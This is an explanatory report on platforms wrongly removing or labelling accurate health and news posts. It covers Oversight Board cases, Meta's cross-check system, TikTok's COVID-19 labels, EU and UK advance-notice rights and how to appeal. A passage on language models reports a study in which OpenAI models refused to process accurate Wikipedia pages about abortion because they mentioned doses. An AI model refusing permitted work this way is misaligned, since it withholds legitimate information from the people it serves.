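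The 2023 post was a personal account of an eating disorder and recovery. Meta's software flagged it more than two years later, in March 2025, and a reviewer who could see the whole set of pictures judged it a violation. The 2025 post came from a user who identified as a mental health professional and advised people on how to talk about those who look underweight, pairing hurtful remarks with kinder alternatives. The software flagged the third picture, and a reviewer who saw only that picture concluded that the user was encouraging eating disorders. Meta removed the picture, recorded a severe strike and barred the user from livestreaming or posting advertisements for 30 days.

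The professional's post repeated what it was correcting, and showing the reviewer only one of several pictures made a mistake more likely. But missing context only partly explains the removals. The Board found it difficult to understand how anyone could have judged even that one picture to be a violation, and the person who removed the recovery story had seen all of it.

The appeals then failed for a different reason. A new reviewer looked at each post and found that it broke no rule. Meta sent both posts for a further check, but nobody could complete it because the pictures wouldn't load in the moderators' software. Meta upheld both removals, even though the only completed reviews on appeal had favored the users. To fix this procedural fault, Meta would need to stop treating an unfinished check as a reason to keep a post down, since better reviewers or classifiers wouldn't solve it.

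The Board asked Meta 14 questions about its rule and how the company enforces it, and Meta answered none. The Board also analysed over 18,000 Instagram posts about eating disorders and found that their number rose sharply during each awareness week. The sample contained only posts that were still visible, so it indicates when wrongful removals would do the most damage but not how many there were.

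Meta responded in January 2026, in an update to its *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* (2025). It described a programme that investigates patterns of false positives, and said that regional experts often monitor reviewers' performance around events like the awareness week. The Board had suggested going further by keeping a calendar of such events and speeding up appeals during them. Meta gave no error counts but declared the recommendation fully implemented. This is true in a narrow sense, because the Board had only asked it to describe its measures.

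Meta also still removes some educational posts about anatomy. It removed two posts about ovulation under its nudity rule and restored them after the Board intervened, according to the Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023). In 2026 the same thing happened to an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva, which Meta restored behind a "Mark as Sensitive" warning screen, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It isn't clear whether software or a person removed the video. The Oversight Board notes that when Meta puts a warning screen on a post, it also stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account. If that applies here, the restored video will reach few new viewers.

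A ruling that Meta should have allowed a health post doesn't mean the advice in it is sound. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a Facebook video of people burned when a gas truck exploded in Mexico City, in which a narrator warns that a bystander's bucket of water would have introduced bacteria. Meta reversed its decisions on this post and three others after the Board selected them. The narrator may well be right about the bucket, but standard first aid for most burns is cool running water, and a viewer could easily conclude that water should be avoided.

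### Medicines and abortion

In February 2026 a woman posted an Instagram video about the side effects of drugs prescribed for her pregnancy nausea. She also mentioned receiving fentanyl during labor. Hospitals routinely use fentanyl for pain relief, but people also buy it illegally, and Meta's rule on restricted goods forbids users from admitting to taking it as a high-risk drug. Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) reports that software flagged the video, a reviewer removed it, and further human review upheld the removal on appeal. Meta admitted the error only after the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board formally selected the case on 28 July.

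Even when Meta applies this rule correctly and allows a post that discusses taking prescription drugs, the rule limits the post to adults and Meta doesn't recommend it. A pregnant 17-year-old therefore can't see the restored video.

Abortion pills raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, ran the Stop Censoring Abortion campaign, which asked people to report abortion-related posts that platforms had removed or suppressed, and received nearly 100 submissions. Its partners included Plan C, which helps people find abortion pills, and Women on Web (Pinsof, 2025). In *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, EFF's comment to the Board on the pregnancy video, Pinsof and York (2026) report that almost none of the posts and accounts EFF reviewed had broken a stated rule. Meta's most common justification was its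 ban on attempts to buy, sell, give away or ask for pharmaceutical drugs.

Some of the cases look like clear mistakes. After posting about mifepristone, a drug that US regulators have approved for abortion, Red River Women's Clinic lost access to its Facebook account, and RISE, a research center at Emory University, lost access to its Instagram account. Both got their accounts back only after press attention or help from personal contacts. Instagram removed Samantha Shoemaker's posts about abortion pills under its policy on dangerous organisations, which is meant for groups such as terrorists. Other cases are less clear. Lauren Kahre's post on Threads gave the shelf life of two abortion drugs and recommended Plan C as a way to find reliable suppliers. EFF is probably right that the rule it quotes doesn't cover the post, since recommending a directory isn't selling drugs, but a reviewer who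 has to decide in seconds might reasonably hesitate.

The submissions can't establish how often platforms remove this material, although Pinsof and York write that it is happening "at an alarming rate". EFF heard from people who knew about the campaign and had a complaint, and it has no count of the abortion posts that stayed up. Fortune (2025) adds that it is unclear whether removals have increased or people are posting more about abortion. The method could also exaggerate how often users need a contact inside Meta, because someone whose appeal succeeded the next day had little reason to write to EFF. The submissions do show that similar mistakes happened to many separate organisations, often under the same rule. EFF's 2026 comment draws on the same submissions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

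EFF largely blames software and wants Meta to have people review more of the sensitive health posts its software flags. Software may well have made many of these mistakes, although the people whose posts were removed often couldn't tell whether it had. But in the case that prompted EFF's comment, human reviewers removed the video and upheld the removal. More human review will help only if the reviewers know some medicine, or at least have time to check the exceptions.

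Posts about abortion can also run into rules unrelated to medicines. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) criticised a hostile-speech classifier that had flagged posts from the abortion debate. Meta later agreed that the posts were permitted. They expressed opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about health information. Meta also rejected advertisements from MSI, an international provider of contraception and abortion, in six countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Nepal, for vague reasons such as "sensitive content". According to MSI's *Meta and Google restrict access to reproductive health information*, MSI staff in Ghana couldn't use the phrase "pregnancy options" when planning campaigns on Google Ads. Platforms usually have stricter rules for advertisements than for ordinary posts, so an advertiser may have to challenge the rule itself.

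Language models understand medical writing much better than older classifiers, but they can still be too cautious about it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked over time which Wikipedia pages language models refused to process. OpenAI's models refused several pages about abortion, including "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". One stated reason was the presence of "detailed medical instructions or dosages". The study concluded that such refusals had probably become more frequent, although OpenAI had announced no policy change. It also cautioned that a model can respond inconsistently to borderline material and that the study's monitoring system normally ran each query only once per batch.

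The reason given for the chatbot's refusal to process a page is worrying because an accurate page about medical abortion is likely to mention doses. A model can interpret the page correctly and still treat the doses as dangerous. If a platform's LLM reviewer has the same tendency, giving it more context won't necessarily help. The chatbot's refusal didn't remove anyone's post, however, and as far as is known, Meta doesn't use OpenAI's models as its reviewers.

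### TikTok's COVID-19 labels

During the pandemic, TikTok put labels such as "Learn the facts about COVID-19" on many videos. Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022), in *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, collected about 41,600 videos with any of 26 related hashtags in May 2021 and found that 46% carried a warning label, nearly always about COVID-19 or its vaccines. TikTok had labelled 99% of the videos tagged #coronavirus but only 10% of those tagged #mask. The researchers inferred that hashtags triggered the labels, and the content of the videos seemed to matter less.

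To check whether the labels were on the right videos, the researchers drew 500 videos at random and discarded those that were unavailable or not in English, which left 365. Of these, 143 had nothing to do with COVID-19, yet 33 of the 143 carried a COVID-19 label. The other 222 were about the pandemic, and the researchers judged whether each contained misinformation or other harmful content.

| 222 videos about COVID-19 | Labelled | Not labelled |
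|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or harmful content | 20 | 17 |
| Benign | 83 | 102 |

The study's best-known figure is that 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but carried a label. TikTok had labelled 83 of the 185 benign videos, a false positive rate of about 45%. About 81% of the 103 labels were therefore mistaken. TikTok had labelled 54% of the harmful videos, so a harmful video was only slightly more likely to carry a label than a benign one. One of the wrongly labelled videos came from the World Health Organization (WHO) and warned young people that they could catch the virus too.

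All of these figures depend on Ling and colleagues' stated assumption that only misinformation or harmful content should carry a label. TikTok may have meant the labels to direct anyone watching a video about COVID-19 to official advice, in which case a label on the WHO's video was redundant rather than wrong. Judging which videos needed a label was also rather subjective. When two of the researchers coded the same 50 videos, they agreed less about this than about anything else they coded, and one of them then coded the rest alone. The labels on the 33 unrelated videos are harder to defend, whatever purpose TikTok had in mind.

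The study describes a system from 2021. The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, and much of the debate about labels has since moved to AI-generated media. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, still cites the 37.3% as an example of inconsistent labelling, which is fair, but the figure doesn't measure TikTok's current error rate. Sekwenz also examined the EU's database of statements of reasons, the notices in which platforms explain their restrictions. From September 2023 to April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million statements concerning synthetic media. Around 130 million reported removals and only 1.4 million reported labels. The category describes the type of content rather than the reason for the restriction, so these figures don't show how much health information platforms removed. They suggest, however, that a study of labels alone would now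 miss most of what platforms do to synthetic media.

### When the accuracy itself is in dispute

TikTok seems to have labelled videos without checking their claims, but in the case of *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, someone did check. In November 2021 the journal published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. A former employee, Brook Jackson, alleged that the company had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. Readers soon reported trouble sharing the article on Facebook. Some saw a "Missing context" label, and others were warned that people who repeatedly share false information might have their posts moved lower in the news feed.

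People at Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation that worked for Facebook, had chosen the rating, and Facebook's systems then attached it to the article as users shared it. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the journal's editors called the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and complained that it had identified no factual error. Lead Stories replied that the rating didn't imply one, because Facebook had created "Missing context" for true material that could mislead without further information. Lead Stories said the article didn't show that problems at a few sites had undermined the whole trial's results, but opponents of vaccination were sharing it as though it did. It added that Facebook had written the wording of the warnings.

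An accurate article can still leave many readers with a false impression of a vaccine. But the journal was right to object to Facebook's warning about sharing false information, because Facebook's own fact-checker hadn't rated the article false. A better classifier would have made no difference. Under Facebook's programme, a publisher had to appeal to the fact-checker, and useful evidence would have addressed what the article implied about the trial as well as whether each sentence was true.

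In the same month, Instagram stopped users from tagging the account of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, and told them that the account had repeatedly posted false content about COVID-19 or vaccines. It isn't clear which posts led to the restriction, or whether it came from software, a fact-checker's ratings or a moderator. Cochrane's reputation makes a mistake likely but doesn't prove one. Cochrane also had less to respond to than *The BMJ*, which could answer a published argument from a named organisation.

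Sometimes a platform enforces a rule correctly and later decides that the rule assumed too much certainty. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and governments renewed their interest in the possibility of a laboratory accident. A post that made the claim in March broke the rule at the time, so its removal wasn't a false positive. The virus's origin remains unsettled. The post's author could best have argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify a ban, but that argument would have had to reach the people who write the rules.

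## Checks before removal for journalists and other known sources

The platform restored the user's breast cancer post in December, after October's awareness campaign had ended. A platform can prevent this only by catching the error before the removal takes effect. It can hold the decision for a second review, or tell the publisher what it intends to do and wait for an answer. A second review happens inside the company, and the publisher may never hear of it. Advance notice is slower, but it involves the person who knows most about the item.

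No large platform could check every decision before removing content. In its December 2022 opinion on Meta's second reviews, the Oversight Board reported that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. Platforms therefore have to choose which decisions to check, which they can do by the risk of a mistake or by who posted the item.

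### How cross-check works

Meta's second-review system, cross-check, began in 2013 with lists of users, such as elected officials, journalists and important business partners, whose posts staff thought it especially risky to remove by mistake. Most employees could add names to the lists until September 2020. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that a confidential internal review in 2019 called the favouritism towards listed users "not publicly defensible" and said they could break the rules without consequences. After the newspaper exposed the system in 2021, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice.

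Cross-check now has two parts. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, last updated in November 2024, explains how each works.

General Secondary Review can cover any user. When software or a reviewer decides that an item breaks a rule, a program called the cross-check ranker estimates how much a mistake would matter. The estimate depends on the topic's sensitivity, the penalty's severity, the probability that the decision is wrong, the number of people likely to see the item, and the account's sensitivity. Contractors or Meta's regional staff check the highest-ranked items before any penalty takes effect.

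Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, which got its current name in April 2024, applies to accounts that Meta has listed. If Meta's systems flag a post from a listed account, the post stays up while a regional team reviews it. If that team finds no violation, the matter usually ends there. If it finds one, a more specialised escalations team normally has to confirm it before Meta removes the post. Being listed also helps in General Secondary Review, because the ranker bases its account-sensitivity score largely on the same lists.

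A separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends a case back to further reviewers until a majority agree. Meta asks for more reviews when an item is spreading quickly, has many views or could do serious harm. Suppose that each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases, against 10% for a single reviewer. (These figures are invented.)

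Having three reviewers vote helps less when they make mistakes for the same reason, for instance because all three see only one picture from a set. Three runs of the same language model would probably share even more mistakes, so a platform that replaced its reviewers with them would lose much of the benefit. Meta promised additional human review, but it did so before its large-scale move to language models in 2026.

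Few moderation decisions go through cross-check. In 2021 it handled several thousand reviews a day, while Meta was acting on millions of items. The description of cross-check covers posts, pages, profiles and groups but doesn't mention link filters, so it's unclear whether it could have stopped Meta from blocking the Kansas Reflector's website.

### Who gets on the list

The lists included about 660,000 users and entities in October 2021, the latest date for which Meta's description gives a figure. Among them were prominent public figures and publishers, politicians and government bodies, human rights defenders and dissidents whom opponents might mass-report, people caught up in sudden news events, and high-value advertisers. Meta also listed some accounts for legal reasons.

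The Oversight Board concluded in 2022 that the system seemed designed mainly to satisfy business concerns. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but it was less clear how journalists and civil society organisations could be listed. Listed users' posts also reached reviewers who could apply every exception in the rules, while ordinary users' posts seldom did. This matters for accurate health information, which is often permitted only because of an exception.

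Meta took more than five days on average to decide about listed users' posts. Flagged posts stay up during the review, so the delay does no harm when the post is an accurate report, but a post that incites violence stays up for the days when most people see it. The Board recommended hiding the most severe material during the review. That would limit the harm, but it would also hide some accurate war reporting that a classifier had wrongly flagged.

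The Board also found that Meta couldn't show whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Cross-check probably reduces mistakes, but without error counts, nobody outside the company can tell by how much, or whether listed users' posts sometimes stay up for other reasons.

Several of the Board's 32 recommendations concerned the lists. Meta agreed to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from purely commercial ones "wherever possible", and to explore letting civil society groups nominate candidates. It refused to let users apply or to publish its detailed criteria, arguing that bad actors would try to game the process. Keeping exact thresholds secret makes sense, but refusing to let journalists apply is harder to justify, since Meta could turn down unsuitable applicants. Users can already ask to be left off the list, though Meta won't tell them whether they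 are on it.

Three years later, journalists still had few ways to get onto Meta's cross-check list. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) reports that Meta often lists journalists after it has wrongly acted against them, or when their coverage of a crisis brings them to its attention. Meta also considers follower numbers. Cross-check did not cover a freelance news page in Somaliland with about 90,000 followers, which a human reviewer wrongly removed. Meta declined to give the Board an overview of which East African journalists and media it had listed.

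Meta also runs a Journalist Registration Program, which mainly protects reporters against hacking and impersonation. Registration can help a journalist get on the list but doesn't guarantee a place. To enrol, a journalist must work for an organisation with a registered news page and supply five bylined articles, a staff biography or a work email address. The employment requirement excludes freelancers, and the programme is available only in some regions. The Board asked Meta to seek out journalists in repressive countries and to judge follower numbers against the size of the local market. For now, keeping a record of every removal Meta has reversed may help an outlet get listed, because past mistakes are among the reasons Meta gives for listing an account.

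### The European right to advance notice

A publisher can't demand a place in cross-check, but in the European Union it can claim a right to advance notice under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a regulation adopted in April 2024. Article 18 has applied since 8 August 2025 and covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The outlet must first submit a declaration to the platform. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it has to declare that it:

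- is a media service provider, which means that it provides programmes or press publications professionally and has editorial responsibility for them
- publishes its legal name, contact details, owners and income from state advertising
- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, non-EU countries and bodies that those countries control or finance
- answers to a media regulator in at least one member state, or follows a widely recognised system of professional self-regulation, such as a press council
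- does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control

The outlet must also give its own contact details and those of its regulator or press council. The platform publishes the declaration without the outlet's name and contact details, and must say without undue delay whether it accepts the declaration.

If the platform thinks one of the outlet's videos breaks its terms, it must send the outlet a statement of reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before removing the video or showing it to fewer people. It may allow less time in an officially recognised crisis, provided the outlet can still answer meaningfully. If the platform goes ahead, it must tell the outlet without undue delay.

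The outlet can reply before the platform decides, but it can't block the decision. Article 18 doesn't require the platform to address the reply in its decision or to have a person read it. A language model could flag the video, draft the statement of reasons and assess the reply without breaching the article's wording. The outlet also has little time to respond. If the platform sends a notice on Friday evening, the time to reply ends on Saturday evening, so a small newsroom that has made a declaration needs a contact address that somebody checks at weekends.

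Article 18 also gives media providers remedies after a restriction. Platforms must decide their complaints with priority, and a representative body, such as a trade association, can act for the outlet. An outlet that has submitted a declaration to a platform can demand a dialogue aimed at stopping repeated restrictions if it believes they lack good grounds. It can then ask the European Board for Media Services, which brings together national media regulators, for an opinion on the outcome. If the dialogue fails or the platform rejects the declaration, the outlet can turn to mediation or a dispute body.

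Platforms must report every year how often they restricted declared outlets for breaking platform terms, which clauses they applied, and how many declarations they rejected. These reports should provide figures specific to the treatment of news, unlike platforms' overall precision rates.

The exceptions are broad. A platform can act without notice when it is meeting its legal duties on illegal content, the protection of minors or "systemic risks", a category in the EU's Digital Services Act that can include disinformation. A platform that mistakes an accurate report on vaccine side effects for disinformation may therefore treat the removal as part of its work on systemic risk and skip the notice, even though a reply from the newsroom could easily correct this kind of mistake. A court might read the exception more narrowly, but the outlet would have to bring the case after the report had come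 down. Under the regulation's preamble, labelling under a platform's terms also shouldn't count as restricting visibility, so a publisher gets no warning before the platform attaches a misleading label.

### Getting a declaration accepted

The regulation depends on outlets declaring themselves, but it doesn't explain in detail how platforms should handle the declarations. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (February 2026) fills some of the gaps. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

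The Commission recommends a simple tick-box form that covers all of an outlet's accounts and is available in every official language of the countries where the platform operates. An outlet can attach evidence, but a platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it. The platform should decide only whether the outlet meets the declared conditions, not whether it likes the outlet's content or thinks the content breaks its rules. Otherwise, the platform could use a classifier's past mistakes about an outlet as grounds to deny it the protection meant to prevent such mistakes.

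If a platform doubts that an outlet answers to a regulator or press council, for instance because it cannot find the outlet in a public register, it should ask the body that the outlet has named. If that body confirms the claim and the outlet meets the other conditions, the platform should accept the declaration at once. It can later withdraw its acceptance only if the outlet stops meeting a condition.

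Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can review the published declarations and flag suspicious ones, but they can't remove an outlet from the list. When a group flags a problem, the platform should seek confirmation from the regulator or the self-regulatory body before it acts. Platforms should also provide a human contact for these exchanges, explain any rejection and tell the outlet how to challenge it.

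This division of labour is sensible, but it works better for some conditions than for others. A press council knows who its members are, but it may not know whether a foreign government is secretly paying one of them. The Commission suggests that platforms consult public databases on media ownership, which will help only if those databases list the true owner.

In March, seven months after the article began to apply, *Lost and found* (Bergmann, 2026) compared platforms' procedures for taking declarations. It comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public service broadcasters.

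| Platform | How an outlet declares | EBU's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Tick-box form covering all accounts at once | Straightforward, and a model for the others |
| YouTube | Form for one account at a time | Works, but tedious for outlets with several channels |
| TikTok | Word document sent by email, covering several accounts | Asks for too much detail |
| X | Google form that requires a Google account | Apparently no way to declare several accounts together |
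| LinkedIn | Email with the relevant information | Works, but basic |

Many outlets had trouble finding the forms, and the Apple App Store, Google Play and Snapchat had none. The EBU accused platforms of falling short of their obligations and urged the Commission to step up its oversight in *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026), a statement from the previous month. The EBU's members stand to benefit from the law, so it isn't a neutral judge, although anyone can check whether a form exists. Its comparison covers only how easy it is to declare, so Meta's easy form and TikTok's clumsy one don't show whether either platform then sends the notices.

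### The British version

The UK has legislated for a similar right, but publishers can't yet rely on it. The government's *Fact sheet on enhanced protections for journalism within the Online Safety Bill* (August 2022) described the proposal as a "temporary must carry" provision. Parliament put it into section 18 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, but in May 2026 the official text still marked that section "prospective", meaning it had not come into force.

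From 10 July to 2 October 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, consulted on draft guidance in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). Mondaq's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* gives mid-2027 as the date for the final policy statements. A British newspaper that loses a post today therefore shouldn't base its appeal on section 18 of the Act.

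Once in force, the duties will bind "Category 1" services. A service can qualify by having more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content, according to Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*. SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) gives Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as examples. Before acting against a "recognised news publisher" or its content, a Category 1 service will have to tell the publisher what it plans to do and which of its terms it is relying on. If the content is journalistic, the service must also explain how it took free expression into account. It must then give the publisher a reasonable time to reply, consider the reply and address it in its decision.

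The British act lets a platform skip the notice if the content amounts to certain offences or could make the platform legally liable if it stayed up. The platform must then quickly justify doing so and let the publisher ask for a reversal. If it concludes that it should have given notice, it must swiftly restore the material. Article 18 of the European act contains no such remedy, but it sets a fixed period of 24 hours, while the British act lets the platform decide what period is reasonable.

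The two laws also cover different mistakes. The comparison below assumes that the publisher qualifies and, in the EU, that the platform has accepted its declaration.

| Mistake | Notice in the EU | Notice in the UK, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier misreads a news report as support for violence | Yes, unless the platform relies on an exception | Yes, unless the platform relies on an exception |
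| A filter blocks links to the site that readers have shared | Doubtful, because readers posted them | Probably, because shared links count as publisher content |
| The platform suspends a page for "inauthentic behaviour" | Doubtful, because the content isn't the reason | Yes, whatever the reason |
| The platform adds a misleading warning label | No | Yes, unless only children see the label |
| Someone makes a bogus copyright claim | Probably not, if the platform treats the item as illegal | Not if the platform reasonably fears liability, but it must explain itself afterwards |

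These are readings of the two texts, and no court has to agree with them. On paper, though, the British duties would cover more of what has actually happened to newsrooms. The Kansas Reflector lost mostly links, including many that readers had posted, and Meta said that its removal of the *Romanian Tribune*'s page had nothing to do with content. (Both papers are American, so neither law would have helped them.)

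Ofcom's proposals also cover some journalism from outside established publishers. The law firm Wiggin (2026) notes that platforms would need a dedicated, faster complaints process for journalistic content. Ofcom defines this as UK-linked content created for journalism, which can include users' own posts. A freelancer could therefore get a quicker appeal but, unlike a recognised publisher, would not get advance notice.

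### Should the media get special treatment?

One argument for protecting known sources is that the publisher's identity is evidence about whether a flag is right, so a platform that ignores it wastes its reviewers' time. If ten of every 11 flags on medical journals and established newsrooms are mistaken, as in the earlier example, but only one removal in ten is mistaken overall, an hour spent checking these sources prevents about nine times as many wrongful removals as an hour spent checking at random.

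Lists also save time during a breaking story, because a platform that has already listed an outlet doesn't have to work out whether the person filming an explosion is a reporter. Readers lose something when a report on an election or an epidemic disappears, even if the newspaper hardly notices the lost traffic. An outlet with named owners, a corrections policy and a press council also gives people somewhere to complain if its report is wrong.

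But the statistical argument supports protecting any source that rarely breaks the rules, which would include a careful health charity but not a reckless newspaper. High-spending advertisers would also need a good record to qualify. Meta has said that it was exploring the number of past false positives as a criterion for its list, which fits the argument much better than follower numbers do.

If media outlets have a legal right to notice, someone has to decide which outlets qualify. If a government regulator decides, a government that controls the regulator can help friendly outlets and obstruct critical ones. Press councils are more independent of the state, but the Commission acknowledges that they are better developed in some EU countries than in others. Platforms may know little about local journalism and have an interest in limiting their own obligations. The European system divides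 the decision among regulators, press councils and platforms, which makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the process but gives small outlets more parties to satisfy.

Disinformation outlets can make the same declaration. If a platform accepts one from a site that invents stories, the site gets 24 hours' warning before a removal, and a false report about a polling station could do most of its damage in that time. The exception for systemic risks reduces this danger, since it lets a platform act at once against disinformation that threatens an election. But it also lets a platform skip the notice when it mistakes an accurate report for disinformation. Redrafting can change what the exception covers, but no wording will stop platforms from misjudging whether a report falls under it. Requiring a platform to explain itself promptly after an urgent removal, as the British act does, seems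 better than making it wait every time or requiring no explanation at all.

Many accurate sources gain little from these protections. Freelancers count as media providers in principle under the Commission's guidelines, but they must still answer to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory system. The clinic that lost its Facebook account after posting about mifepristone isn't a media outlet, and neither is Cochrane in the ordinary sense. Even medical journals may fall outside the European act, because it takes its definition of a press publication from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which excludes scientific journals. A health charity's magazine might be covered, since the act extends to a separable part of a service, but its advice posts probably wouldn't be. Article 18 therefore offers the least help to the sources whose posts most often depend on a medical exception.

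Choosing posts for review by risk avoids having to define who counts as a journalist or known source, so General Secondary Review is open to everyone. But the ranker has to estimate how likely a decision is to be wrong, and if that estimate comes from a model like the one that misread the post, it may make the same mistake with high confidence. Including predicted reach in the ranking also favours large accounts over a clinic with 800 followers, even though the clinic's followers may need its advice more.

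The severity of the penalty is probably a better basis for deciding which removals to check beforehand than the source's status or a prediction. Removing a whole page or account does the most damage, and it is much rarer than removing single posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta in 2025 to give page removals explicit priority for in-house review. A platform could go further and require a second review before it removes any page with years of harmless history, whoever runs it. That would have covered the *Romanian Tribune*'s page, and possibly the clinic's account, without anyone deciding whether the owner was a journalist. The main danger is a hijacked account that starts posting scams, but the platform could block new posts and leave the old ones up while someone checks.

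## Appealing to the platform itself

When a wrongful removal gets past these checks, the publisher's first remedy is usually an internal complaint, which the platform itself decides. Skipping this step can close off later ones, since the Oversight Board hears users only after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. A well-argued complaint makes a reviewer less likely to repeat the original mistake, though it can still fail if nobody reads it.

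### Reading the notice

The first thing to find out is which rule the platform applied and what exactly it did. In the EU, users have a right to this information. Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service must send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes an item, cuts off payments, or suspends an account because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must arrive no later than the restriction takes effect, and it has to cover:

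- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative
- whether it used automation to find the item or to decide about it
- the law or the clause in its terms that it applied, and why the item breaks it
- how to challenge the decision

Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, points out that users have procedural rights only against the decisions listed in Article 17, although the act defines content moderation much more broadly. A warning label that doesn't make an article less visible is therefore probably not covered.

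Article 17 also has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which roughly means spam. If a platform's filter wrongly marks a newsroom's links as spam, the platform may therefore not send a notice. If the platform blocks links that readers have posted, it probably owes the explanation to the readers, so the newsroom may first hear of the block from them.

Elsewhere, a notice may give almost no explanation. In September 2026, Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, and told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to CBC News reporting cited in *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Users who get a notice like this must either ask Meta's AI support assistant for the reason or guess it from their recent posts.

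It also helps to know whether software or a person made the decision. If it was software, the complaint should supply the context a classifier may have missed. If it was a person, the complaint should explain whatever in the post could have misled a hurried reviewer. This advice is a practical inference, as no platform has published a test of it.

### Saving the evidence and choosing what to appeal

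The publisher should save everything before writing the complaint. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reported that they couldn't download their content after Meta disabled their accounts. A useful file contains the notice, the item's address, the time of the removal, and screenshots showing the caption, the linked article and every picture in a set. (In one of the eating disorder cases, the reviewer saw only one picture.) Posting the item again during the appeal is risky, because a matching bank could detect the copy and the account could get another strike. These precautions, too, are inferences from how the systems work.

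A publisher can lose a post, a page and an account at once, and winning one appeal doesn't necessarily bring back the rest. On Facebook, people run pages through their personal accounts, and Meta sends page appeals and post appeals to separate queues. A publisher that has lost a page and a post should therefore appeal each one separately.

According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), Meta offered no way to appeal strikes or temporary limits on features separately from the decision about the post. To clear a strike, the user had to win the appeal about the post that caused it, even if the post itself no longer mattered.

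An appeal against a page's removal should defend the page itself as well as its posts. Meta has told the Oversight Board that removing several posts within a short time generally produces a single strike, which isn't enough to remove a page with a clean record. If Meta removes such a page along with a few posts, it has presumably objected to something else, such as the page's name, description or cover photo. In 2025 the Board found that the rules on this were scattered across six places and sometimes contradictory. Reading the ones in Meta's Business Center requires a Facebook login, which a banned user may no longer have.

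### The deadline

Users in the EU have at least six months to complain after the platform informs them of its decision. Meta gives people 180 days to appeal a suspension, according to AARP, a US organisation for older people. After that, they can't get another review.

Both limits are generous, but a news report loses most of its value within days, so newsrooms will usually want to appeal at once. However, they may get only one attempt. Constantin reports that when Meta refused an appeal from Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers, it told her she couldn't request another review. A newsroom can appeal both quickly and carefully by preparing the standard parts of a complaint in advance, such as proof of ownership and a list of the people who run its accounts.

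### Answering the rule in the notice

A complaint has to address the rule cited in the notice, and proving that a report is true may not do that. In 2022, for example, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations allowed people to report on banned groups but required them to "clearly indicate their intent", and Meta removed posts whose purpose was unclear. To keep decisions consistent, Meta also preferred its reviewers not to infer intent. If Meta removed a post about a banned group's announcement, pointing out that the headline attributes the announcement to the group's spokesman and that the post links to a full news report would help such a reviewer more than proof that the group made the announcement.

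The table applies the same approach to common reasons for removal.

| Reason in the notice | What the complaint should show | Evidence that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a banned group | The post reports on the group | Linked article, named sources, related coverage |
| Nudity, self-harm or drugs | A medical or educational exception applies | Exact wording of the exception, the full set of pictures, a clinical guideline |
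| Fraud or spam | The offer or website is genuine | Written confirmation from the advertiser, a security scan of the site |
| Inauthentic behaviour | Real, identifiable people run the page | List of administrators, company registration, names of scheduling tools |
| Illegal material posted by a hacker | Someone else controlled the account | Security emails, login records, time of the takeover |

The last column is practical inference. Meta told the Board in 2022 that its moderators didn't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation, so Meta may not know which document persuaded a moderator. Moderators often decide in seconds, so it also seems wise to name the rule and the exception in the first sentence and leave the organisation's history for the end. Evidence that a source is accountable, such as a press council membership or a charity number, doesn't show that a particular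 picture falls under a medical exception.

Some appeal forms may not let users explain any of this. In June 2026 the Board argued that users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal against a ban, and suggested tags such as "it's news reporting". Article 20 of the EU's act requires platforms to let users submit precise and well-substantiated complaints, which is hard to reconcile with a form that has only a single button. With such a form, a reviewer may see only the post, so the caption has to include the explanation, naming the source and stating the purpose.

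### What EU law requires of the platform

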